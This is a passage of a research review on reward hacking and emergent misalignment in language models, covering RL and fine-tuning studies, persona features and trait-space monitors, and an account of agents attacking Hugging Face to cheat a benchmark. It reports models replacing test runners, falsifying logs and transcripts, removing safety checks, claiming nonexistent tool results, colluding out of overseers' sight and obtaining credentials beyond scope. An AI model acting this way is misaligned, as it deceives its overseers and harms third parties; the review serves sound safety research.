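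That is a sensible way to compare runs, and it shows that runs that learn to hack similarly well can differ considerably in misalignment. But if misalignment lags behind hacking, as Schreiber and Goldstein found in supervised fine-tuning, a checkpoint taken at the peak may be too early to show it. Hacking can also return after the first peak. In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the reward collapsed to near zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this and did not report whether misalignment followed the same pattern.

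### Cheating on similar tasks

Golechha and colleagues thought they might have seen so little misalignment because a model could memorise three loopholes that worked on every problem. If each problem needed a different hack, the simplest thing for a model to learn might be a general drive to obtain reward, which they expected to carry over to more tasks.

In June 2026 two researchers reported an experiment that comes close to a test of this idea. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI, on a broad collection of hackable software tasks, some designed so that no single trick would work everywhere. They used no synthetic documents or KL penalty, and they never told the models that hacks existed. Both models found hacks on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, whereas Kimi never announced its hacks. The models also found ways around the design.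 In one environment built to force a new hack on each problem, GPT-OSS learned to replace the test runner with a dummy that always reported success.

The researchers then tested the models on tasks increasingly unlike those used in training. The most similar were programming tasks in new environments, where both trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained versions, and succeeded more often. In one of these environments, a model could speed up its calculations by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. GPT-OSS became steadily more inclined to cheat there as training went on, mostly by doing the long calculations before the timer started, which the researchers had not anticipated.

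Other groups have found the same transfer to similar tasks. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an arithmetic game in which a model can either find a formula that gives the target number or edit the files that define and check the problem. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be hacks, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-weight Qwen model ended up hacking 96% of the games. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, cheats rose from 3% of its passing solutions before fine-tuning to 38% after reinforcement learning. For a version of the model specialised in programming, the share rose from 4% to 41%.

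The models also changed how they cheated. In the arithmetic game, they had learned to overwrite the check, while on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the score, not just one technique. But the effect was weaker on tasks less similar to the training game. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, cheats made up only 14% of the first model's passing solutions. The study also covers only hacking, and leaves open whether the same training leads to deception or other deliberate misconduct.

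Models can differ greatly in how far hacking spreads, even when they are equally able to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models would have looked about equal on a test of their knowledge of exploits alone, so any signal that measures a model's knowledge by questioning it, such as Φ, should be treated with caution.

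### Tasks with a visible score, and tasks without one

The two researchers then used tasks that were less like the training but still had a score to gain, including a chess environment in which a model can cheat against a strong opponent. The results were uneven. The trained models cheated much more than the untrained ones where it was fairly obvious how the score was calculated. Elsewhere, the trained models often tried one exploit and gave up. In a maze task, the model seldom looked through the files, but when it did, it found the function that computed its reward and gamed it.

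The researchers conclude that their models had learned a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them. A strong general drive for reward should have produced gains wherever the score could be gamed, including in the maze. But the researchers allow that the models may have had such a drive and lacked the skill to find exploits in an unfamiliar environment. If so, the same training could have wider effects in a more capable model.

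The tests furthest from the training environment had no score that the model could see or easily guess. The researchers ran all six of Anthropic's misalignment tests, which include scenarios about sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, on both models before and after training. Scores stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training. Scores from the auditing tool Petri hardly changed, and the researchers noticed nothing wrong when they talked with the models at various checkpoints, even though GPT-OSS was by then cheating habitually and openly announcing it.

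Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done with insecure code. This control rules out the simplest explanation, that the models cannot develop misalignment or the tests cannot detect it. It does not show that reinforcement learning should have the same effect as fine-tuning, since only reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts.

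The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade hacking in the strongest terms and called it a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. They reasoned that a model that kept hacking would learn to defy instructions it recognised as good, and might defy instructions on other tasks too. (Inoculation prompting does the reverse, telling the model that hacking is acceptable.) The reward dropped for a while as the model obeyed, then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on one held-out programming test and otherwise behaved as before. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prohibition, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

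School of Reward Hacks (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is a set of examples, most of which show an assistant gaming the way its answer will be judged. Many of the tasks have nothing to do with computers. Models fine-tuned on these examples went on to hack new tasks, including more realistic ones, but some also became misaligned in other ways. So fairly harmless cheating can lead to broader misalignment, at least when a model learns it by imitation. The two researchers' models also cheated more on the non-programming tasks in this set, which means what they learned was not confined to software.

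### Why so little misalignment appeared

One of several explanations the two researchers considered is that GPT-OSS and Kimi have the wrong kind of character for misalignment to spread in reinforcement learning. They think this is unlikely to be the main reason, partly because of the control and partly because Golechha and colleagues had seen some misalignment in GPT-OSS. But those cases came mostly from the smaller model. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model both studies used, showed only a minimal increase in misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' prompted runs and a decrease in the accidental ones. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the two researchers think.

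Another explanation, the reverse of what Golechha and colleagues expected, is that a model that repeats one trick thousands of times might come to see itself as a cheat, while a model that learns many tricks might just acquire skills. This would fit the weak results in the varied environments, but it fits Anthropic's results less well, because the two researchers doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. The comparison with the UK institute's runs doesn't settle the question either, since the two experiments also differed in how the models learned about the hacks.

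That difference is one possible explanation. Synthetic documents might teach a model to see reward hacking as a single category with bad associations, which learning to hack then activates. Without the documents, the model would learn hacking as just another programming skill. As evidence against this, Anthropic and Golechha et al. also saw misalignment in their prompted settings, where the models had read no synthetic documents. But those prompts described the hacks and discouraged them, which could have a similar effect.

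Finally, the training may have been too weak. Kimi was hard to train and in one environment never found a hack. Towards the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random words in a small share of its attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run but could not rule out a problem in the earlier checkpoints. They also tried few seeds, and nearly all of their environments involved software. They consider their result almost no evidence against the view that reward hacking could lead to serious misalignment in future models.

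Publication bias could skew the evidence in the other direction. Researchers have mentioned unpublished, failed attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching models to hack. If there are many such failures, the published studies overstate how often learning to hack leads to broad misalignment, but nobody can judge the quality of experiments that were never written up.

### Clean answers, misaligned actions

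In March 2026, OpenAI made a similar observation about a much more capable model, its reasoning model o3. OpenAI was studying metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen when that is not part of the task. Metagaming increased in o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, yet the model showed no sign of the "misaligned persona" that OpenAI had found after fine-tuning on incorrect data. OpenAI also found no misaligned answers when it gave the model Betley and colleagues' questions and the questions about goals from Anthropic's study.

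This is weaker support than it seems, because successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training. If misbehaviour in training predicts misalignment on unrelated tasks, a model that seldom hacks should also answer the questions well.

o3 gave these clean answers while misbehaving in other tests. In one scenario, the model records values that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. It took the misaligned action in 95% of attempts near the end of this stage of training, and the finished model did so in 0.7% after safety training. This scenario pushes the model hard towards its goal. In a related scenario without that strong push, the rate was already high early on and showed no net rise, so OpenAI's data do not show that reinforcement learning caused the misconduct. They do show that a model can pass the open questions and still be untrustworthy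 when it has something to gain.

### Wide harm from a narrow aim

The studies above count a model as broadly misaligned if it does harm where there is no score to gain. A model that does harm only to raise its score would not count as broadly misaligned, but it could still do a great deal of damage. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group.

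OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task.

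The agents did not just submit those answers, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI's set-up had no such check. To find out how this imagined check worked, some agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They obtained production credentials and reached private databases and repositories. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat.

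Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Many wanted to tamper with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. But the agents said they wanted to fool the scorer. Unlike models in the insecure-code experiments, they expressed no wish to harm people or take power.

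A developer might want to predict whether a model will break into a company's servers to do well on a benchmark, and the open-ended questions about humans and AI were not designed to test that. OpenAI's training presumably never rewarded such a break-in, so the agents pursued a familiar aim through new behaviour. Even if a model's hack rate is a poor guide to its answers about taking over the world, it could help predict what the model will do when given an impossible task and an unguarded route to a high score. The tests at different distances from the training tasks support this, since hacking spread furthest where the model could see what would be rewarded.

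Score-seeking could also do less visible harm. AI companies increasingly use models for research, including safety research. A model that seeks a good assessment has a reason to make a failed safety experiment look like a success, and the people who rely on the result may not notice. But a model that seeks only a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to hide its character for months or to sabotage later attempts to correct it, and people are more likely to discover its misconduct early, as they did here.

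The Hugging Face case doesn't establish that hacking in training predicted the attack. The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR also could not question the unreleased model, so its report does not show whether that model would have passed the character tests that Kimi and GPT-OSS passed.

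## What carries misalignment from one task to another

Some models that learned to cheat also became misaligned on unrelated tasks, while others only got better at cheating. Researchers have two main explanations for how misalignment spreads. The first is that training on bad behaviour strengthens a general trait, such as a malicious character, that affects everything the model does. The second is that training changes how the model responds to prompts like those in the training data, with a weaker effect on less similar prompts.

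The difference matters for prediction. Suppose that misalignment at checkpoint k on a test prompt x is roughly a product:

misalignment(k, x) ≈ T(k) · g(x)

T(k) is the strength of whatever training has instilled by checkpoint k, and g(x) is how readily prompt x brings it out. If the trait is general, g depends only on how much room the prompt leaves for a harmful answer. A good measurement of T on the training task would then predict behaviour on every task, and a prediction rule fitted to one training dataset would work for another. If misalignment spreads by similarity, g also depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. The same measurement would then predict behaviour well on similar tasks and badly on dissimilar ones, and a rule fitted to one dataset could fail on another.

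### OpenAI's persona features

The "misaligned persona" that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is the best-known candidate for a general trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). This is a second network that rewrites GPT-4o's activations as a combination of a few features, here 64 out of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

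Wang and colleagues compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. For ten of these features, adding the direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest was the misaligned persona, which the paper calls the "toxic persona". Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. According to OpenAI, subtracting the persona removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but less of that caused by bad legal advice.

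Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A reckless character is more likely to give wrong advice about cars, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the wrong advice, but it also strengthens the character's other traits.

The persona also appears on training prompts, so it is a possible in-domain signal. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the fine-tuning data, not the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were among the 100 features that had increased most. But they already knew which features mattered, whereas a developer would have to judge from example texts which of the 100 were worrying.

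It is less clear whether the persona becomes more active before behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues report an early rise, but they compared separate models fine-tuned on different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, not successive training steps. With 5% incorrect answers, the toxic persona was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared only at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar claim by the author of CANARY, another internal detector, that up to 7.5% of the data can be harmful without leaving a visible trace in the output. These results suggest that internal measurements are more sensitive than the usual questions, but they don't show that the persona becomes more active before misalignment appears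 within a single run.

The toxic persona was also more active in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking than in a control model. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the main test questions, but it became more deceptive. Wang and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on programming tasks with a grader that missed tampering with the tests, and by the end it tried to hack about 80% of the time. It also gave no misaligned answers to the main questions, but as training went on it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

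So the toxic persona feature seems to have reflected a change that the questions did not detect. It probably did not cause all the misconduct, because artificially strengthening it did not make GPT-4o claim more results from missing tools, but strengthening a separate "deception" feature did. Steering with the toxic persona also produced more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, which did increase under steering with one of the sarcasm features. Even OpenAI's evidence therefore points to a small group of related traits, and a developer who tracked only one of them could miss a model that was getting worse in another way.

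### The general and narrow solutions

The persona explanation doesn't explain why a model would take on a whole character when it only needs to give bad advice on one subject. One group of researchers tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice and behaves well otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice failed, because the resulting model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects failed too. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well.

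They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine:

loss on bad medical answers + β · KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The general solution that ordinary fine-tuning produces reached a lower loss on the medical data than this narrow solution, with a smaller change to the weights. Random noise in the trained weights also damaged the general solution less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

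The researchers hypothesise that the narrow model has a higher loss because it has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to it, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. In an invented example, a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 19 medical questions out of 20, but fails to recognise the twentieth as medical and gives the bad answer only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.33. A model that gives bad answers a probability of 0.8 whatever the subject has an average loss of only 0.22. This would explain how training on a narrow task could favour a general trait.

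If the general solution fits the training data better, misalignment should increase as the training loss falls. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it did in most of their fine-tuning runs. They also varied the learning schedule for one Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, looking for a run that reached the same loss with much less misalignment, and found none. So for a fixed model and dataset, the loss gives some indication of misalignment.

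The experiments with the penalty also show that a clean test result can be misleading. With a smaller β, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers, though a measurement inside the model might have detected it.

### Tracking seven traits during training

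Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built such a measurement and tested it checkpoint by checkpoint. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each one, they gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. At every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction:

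Δs = (h(k) − h(0)) · d

where h(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k, h(0) is the average before fine-tuning, and d is the trait's direction with length 1.

The seven movements were closely related. A single axis, which combines less harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs, which looks much like one general trait. To test whether this axis could identify dangerous checkpoints, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a rule for each of four models on four datasets and applied it to three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned. Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 met this definition.

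| What the rule uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| An "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

How far a model has moved along the main axis predicts misalignment fairly well, but it misses some differences between runs. Two runs of a Llama model had moved equally far, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Measuring several traits separately avoids most of these errors, and three traits (honesty, harmlessness and willingness to accept correction) worked as well as all seven. The best result also depends on the type of rule used to classify checkpoints. A simple linear rule using the same seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of safe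 ones.

Training loss predicted misalignment poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, even though it tracked misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The two results are probably compatible, because Nghiem and colleagues applied the rule to new datasets, and a loss that indicates a model has absorbed bad medical advice may indicate something quite different when the model is trained on number sequences.

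Harmless training also moves a model along the main axis. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For the Llama model, the sensible answers produced 72% as much total drift as the dangerous ones. But after training on sensible answers, none of the four models gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% after training on dangerous answers. A developer who monitored only total drift would have stopped some harmless runs.

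The monitor rarely gives advance notice. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. The monitor's neutral prompts are unrelated to the training data, so it is a replacement for the test on unrelated tasks rather than an in-domain signal. It could save a developer most of the cost of running that test, which Nghiem and colleagues consider its main use.

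The forecast also has to be fitted to runs in which models became misaligned. When the researchers removed nearly all such examples from the fitting data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, the best type of rule missed every dangerous checkpoint without refitting and 16.4% of them after refitting. The traits that mattered most for the forecast differed between models, with a typical rank correlation of only 0.04. If there is a general trait, each model seems to have its own version of it, and *An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on whether it has a stable internal signature at all.

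### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that developers can predict it before training begins. They took 822 prompts that people had written to chatbots, all of which left room for a harmful answer. They recorded the activations that each prompt produced in the model before fine-tuning, and did the same for the training prompts. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data is

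distance(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), c)

where a(x) is the activation for the prompt, c is the average activation over the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts had not simply drawn more evil answers from the start.

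Li and colleagues calculated this correlation after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the network layer with the strongest correlation, though many layers gave similar results. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from how open-ended a prompt is. This can't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no link between open-endedness and distance.

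Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, or rephrasing it, could change the evilness of the answer a great deal. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but a developer would have that direction only after training and testing a model. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that a test question produced before fine-tuning, and could predict only 20 to 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model answered it.

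Li and colleagues make their strongest case against a single general trait by comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, and that removing it from one model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that those models all started from the same checkpoint. Their datasets also all consisted of advice, so Li and colleagues added insecure code. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

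They then removed each direction from the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If both datasets had strengthened the same trait, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers. So a developer's probe built on one kind of misbehaviour may be useless for detecting another, or may even rate misaligned answers as aligned.

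Their comparison with models told to act evil is less convincing. Li and colleagues report an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and evilness for such models, and conclude that fine-tuning does something different from adopting an evil persona. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning. So in at least one model, prompting an evil persona produced the same pattern that is supposed to rule personas out.

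### The kind of task matters more than the subject

Training and test data can be similar in subject, such as medicine, or in the kind of task, such as giving advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all 12.

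Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily between tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too, but less likely to write harmful summaries. Misalignment did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because in both the model tells the user what to do. Li and colleagues also found that the type of task mattered, as the same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when they rewrote it as programming tasks instead of questions and answers.

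Askin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them set exactly how similar the tasks and subjects were. Misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had already learned well when the harmful fine-tuning began. This could matter for in-domain signals, because it suggests that the same rate of misbehaviour has different consequences on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But the result comes from only six tasks, none with harmful content.

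If the kind of task matters most, a model's hack rate in programming should predict its behaviour on other scored tasks better than it predicts its opinions on humans and AI. The reinforcement learning experiments on open models fit this, since hacking carried over to new programming environments and became less common where no score was visible. This support is only indirect, because Li, Askin and their colleagues induced misalignment by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

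### Misalignment from good examples

In the experiments so far, the training data contained something bad that a developer could notice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned four small models on appropriate answers, such as advice to select farm animals for breeding by sex, and then asked them about similar decisions concerning people. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to keep and share research data raised the share of misaligned answers about users' private data from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

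The models mostly got worse only in the area their training data covered. The clearest exception was a small Llama model that also became worse on privacy after training on descriptions of physical danger. On Betley and colleagues' questions, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected area did.

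Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. They found that before fine-tuning, the test questions produced activations similar to those of the training questions, and that training then shifted both in similar directions. They had written the two sets of questions to resemble each other, so such large effects may be rare in ordinary training. The effect persisted but weakened when they reworded the questions.

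There was no misbehaviour on the training task here, so measuring it could not have given a warning. There is also little sign of a general trait. A developer would have had to consider where else the trained behaviour might apply and test for it there.

### Where the explanations meet, and what would separate them

The two explanations are compatible if training strengthens a trait and similarity determines which tasks it appears on. Nghiem and colleagues average over neutral prompts, which estimates the trait's overall strength at each checkpoint. Li and colleagues compare prompts for a single trained model, which shows where that model misbehaves most. Distance alone cannot predict when in training a model will become misaligned, because it is fixed before training starts. A developer might therefore track the trait's strength during training and use distance to choose which tasks to test.

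A stricter version of the trait explanation, in which g depends only on the prompt, is harder to defend. It implies that a model twice as misaligned as another on one task should be about twice as misaligned on every task. Askin and colleagues provide a rough check. They trained student models to imitate a misaligned teacher, using the same prompts each time. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from two students of the same type.

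| Teacher's harmful training | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

The first student is nearly eight times as misaligned as the second on medical tutoring, but about equally misaligned on sports summaries. A single trait with a fixed g would not produce such different ratios. A looser version of that explanation could still fit, because the first student is at least as misaligned as the second on all four tasks. In this version, both students have the same trait at different strengths, and the rate of harmful summaries reaches its ceiling at a low strength.

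Similarity to the training data also doesn't explain all of these results. When Askin and colleagues swapped the written answers but kept each student with the same teacher, the student's pattern of misalignment still followed its teacher's. The student of the medical tutor gave 61.5% misaligned answers on medical tutoring even when it learned from answers written by the other model. In related experiments, students became misaligned after training on answers that the researchers had filtered to remove anything harmful. One group of Llama students went from 6.7% misaligned answers to an average of 57.6%. Whatever passes from teacher to student in these cases isn't visible in the text, so neither the behaviour in the training data nor its subject would have revealed it.

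Suppose a model trained on harmful tutoring were clearly more misaligned when tutoring than one trained on harmful summaries, and clearly less misaligned when summarising. A single shared trait could not explain this crossover, however much its strength differed between the two models. To test what this means for in-domain signals, researchers could choose a checkpoint from each run so that the toxic persona is equally active in both on the training prompts, then compare the two on tasks increasingly different from each dataset. If the trait is general, the checkpoints should be about equally misaligned on every task. If misalignment spreads according to how similar a task is to the training data, each checkpoint should be more misaligned on tasks close to its own dataset, and the persona's activity on the training prompts should predict misalignment less well as the tasks become less similar.

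## Whether misalignment on unrelated tasks comes with the trained behaviour or after it

Similarity to the training data helps to explain where a model misbehaves, but a developer monitoring a training run also needs to know when misalignment on unrelated tasks starts. If it grows along with the trained behaviour, the developer can estimate one from the other. If it starts after the model has mastered the task, misbehaviour in the training environment has already levelled off and looks the same at a harmless checkpoint as at a dangerous one. Researchers who tracked the two during supervised fine-tuning on bad examples have reported both patterns, partly because they measured different things.

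### Skill first, misalignment later

Schreiber and Goldstein make the main case that misalignment comes after the trained behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 sentence completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The alignment gap is how far a model's average score falls below that of a copy trained on secure code.

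Of 23 runs of the open models on insecure code, seven ended with a statistically significant gap. Four of the seven came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the only two models affected in both of their runs. To measure the trained skill, Schreiber and Goldstein gave each checkpoint held-out programming tasks and calculated

task progress = (S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_end)

where S is a security score for the code that the checkpoint writes, S₀ is the score before fine-tuning and S_end is the score after it. The security score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. In the seven misaligned runs, task progress averaged 93% at the last checkpoint they classed as safe.

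DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the pattern most clearly. These are the results for one of its two runs:

| | Step 8 | Step 12 | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 93.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Alignment gap | near zero | significant | 3.06 points |

After step 12, task progress had only 0.3 percentage points left to gain, but the gap kept widening. In the other run, task progress had already reached 100% at step 8, when the model still counted as safe, and the final gap was 4.42 points. Task progress alone therefore could not distinguish the step 8 model from the much more misaligned final one. Misalignment developed later than the skill, but it was already significant by step 12 of about 40.

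Task progress would also be hard to use as a warning of misalignment. The formula divides by the total change over the run, so every run finishes at 100%, including the 16 that did not become significantly misaligned. A developer mid-run doesn't know the final score, S_end, and would have to watch for the raw score to level off. Seeing that requires at least one more checkpoint after it begins, and by then both DeepSeek runs were misaligned.

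### How a checkpoint counts as safe

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the gap is not statistically significant, which they define as a p-value of at least 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two copies were in fact equally aligned. It depends on how many completions the researchers could score as well as on the size of the gap, so similar gaps can lead to opposite verdicts. The final checkpoints of four runs show this:

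| Run | Gap | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | below 0.001 | misaligned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | misaligned |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | not misaligned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 100 | 1.34 | 0.205 | not misaligned |

The last run has the largest gap of the four but the weakest evidence for it. A gap of 1.34 on a ten-point scale can have a p-value of 0.205 only if at least one of the two copies had fewer than about 50 usable completions out of 720. This is probably because the researchers excluded completions the judge had marked as code, which models trained on code often produce. If the researchers had counted any gap of at least 0.9 points as misalignment, four of the 12 models would have been consistently misaligned, not two.

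The same problem affects the estimate of when misalignment begins. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the version without instruction training, ended its other run with a gap of 2.29 and a p-value of 0.010. If it had about as many usable completions four steps earlier, a gap of up to roughly 1.7 points would have counted as safe there. That is larger than Qwen3-235B's final gap in either run. The run's last safe checkpoint, at 98.5% task progress, may therefore reflect the test's low sensitivity more than a late start to misalignment. The DeepSeek-V3.1 run in the first table is more convincing, because its gap at step 8 was itself close to zero.

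Their search also tends to date the onset of misalignment too late. They start from the final checkpoint and work backwards until they find one without a significant gap. Suppose a model is significantly misaligned at steps 12 to 24, falls just short of significance at step 28, and is significantly misaligned again from step 32. The search would stop at step 28 and record it as safe, although misalignment began at step 12.

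A smaller discrepancy is that the paper gives the checkpoint spacing as five steps, but the last safe checkpoints of the seven misaligned runs are at steps 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36, all multiples of four. With either spacing, the order of events in the DeepSeek run depends on a single interval. Its task progress rose from 93.3% to 99.7% between steps 8 and 12, and misalignment could have begun at any point between those steps.

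### Untruthfulness comes earlier

The order also depends on which kind of misalignment the researchers measure. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the same checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. Models became significantly less truthful in 13 runs, while the sentence completions showed significant misalignment in seven. Untruthfulness also followed the trained skill more closely, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.07 for the sentence completions. However, one would expect a value near zero for the sentence completions if the average includes the 16 runs without significant misalignment.

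In 11 of the 13 runs, the models had nearly mastered insecure code before their truthfulness declined. In the other two, including the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, it declined almost immediately. That run's sentence completions still counted as safe at 98.5% task progress, but its last safe checkpoint for truthfulness came at 5.9%. Whether its misalignment came with the trained behaviour or after it therefore depends on the measure.

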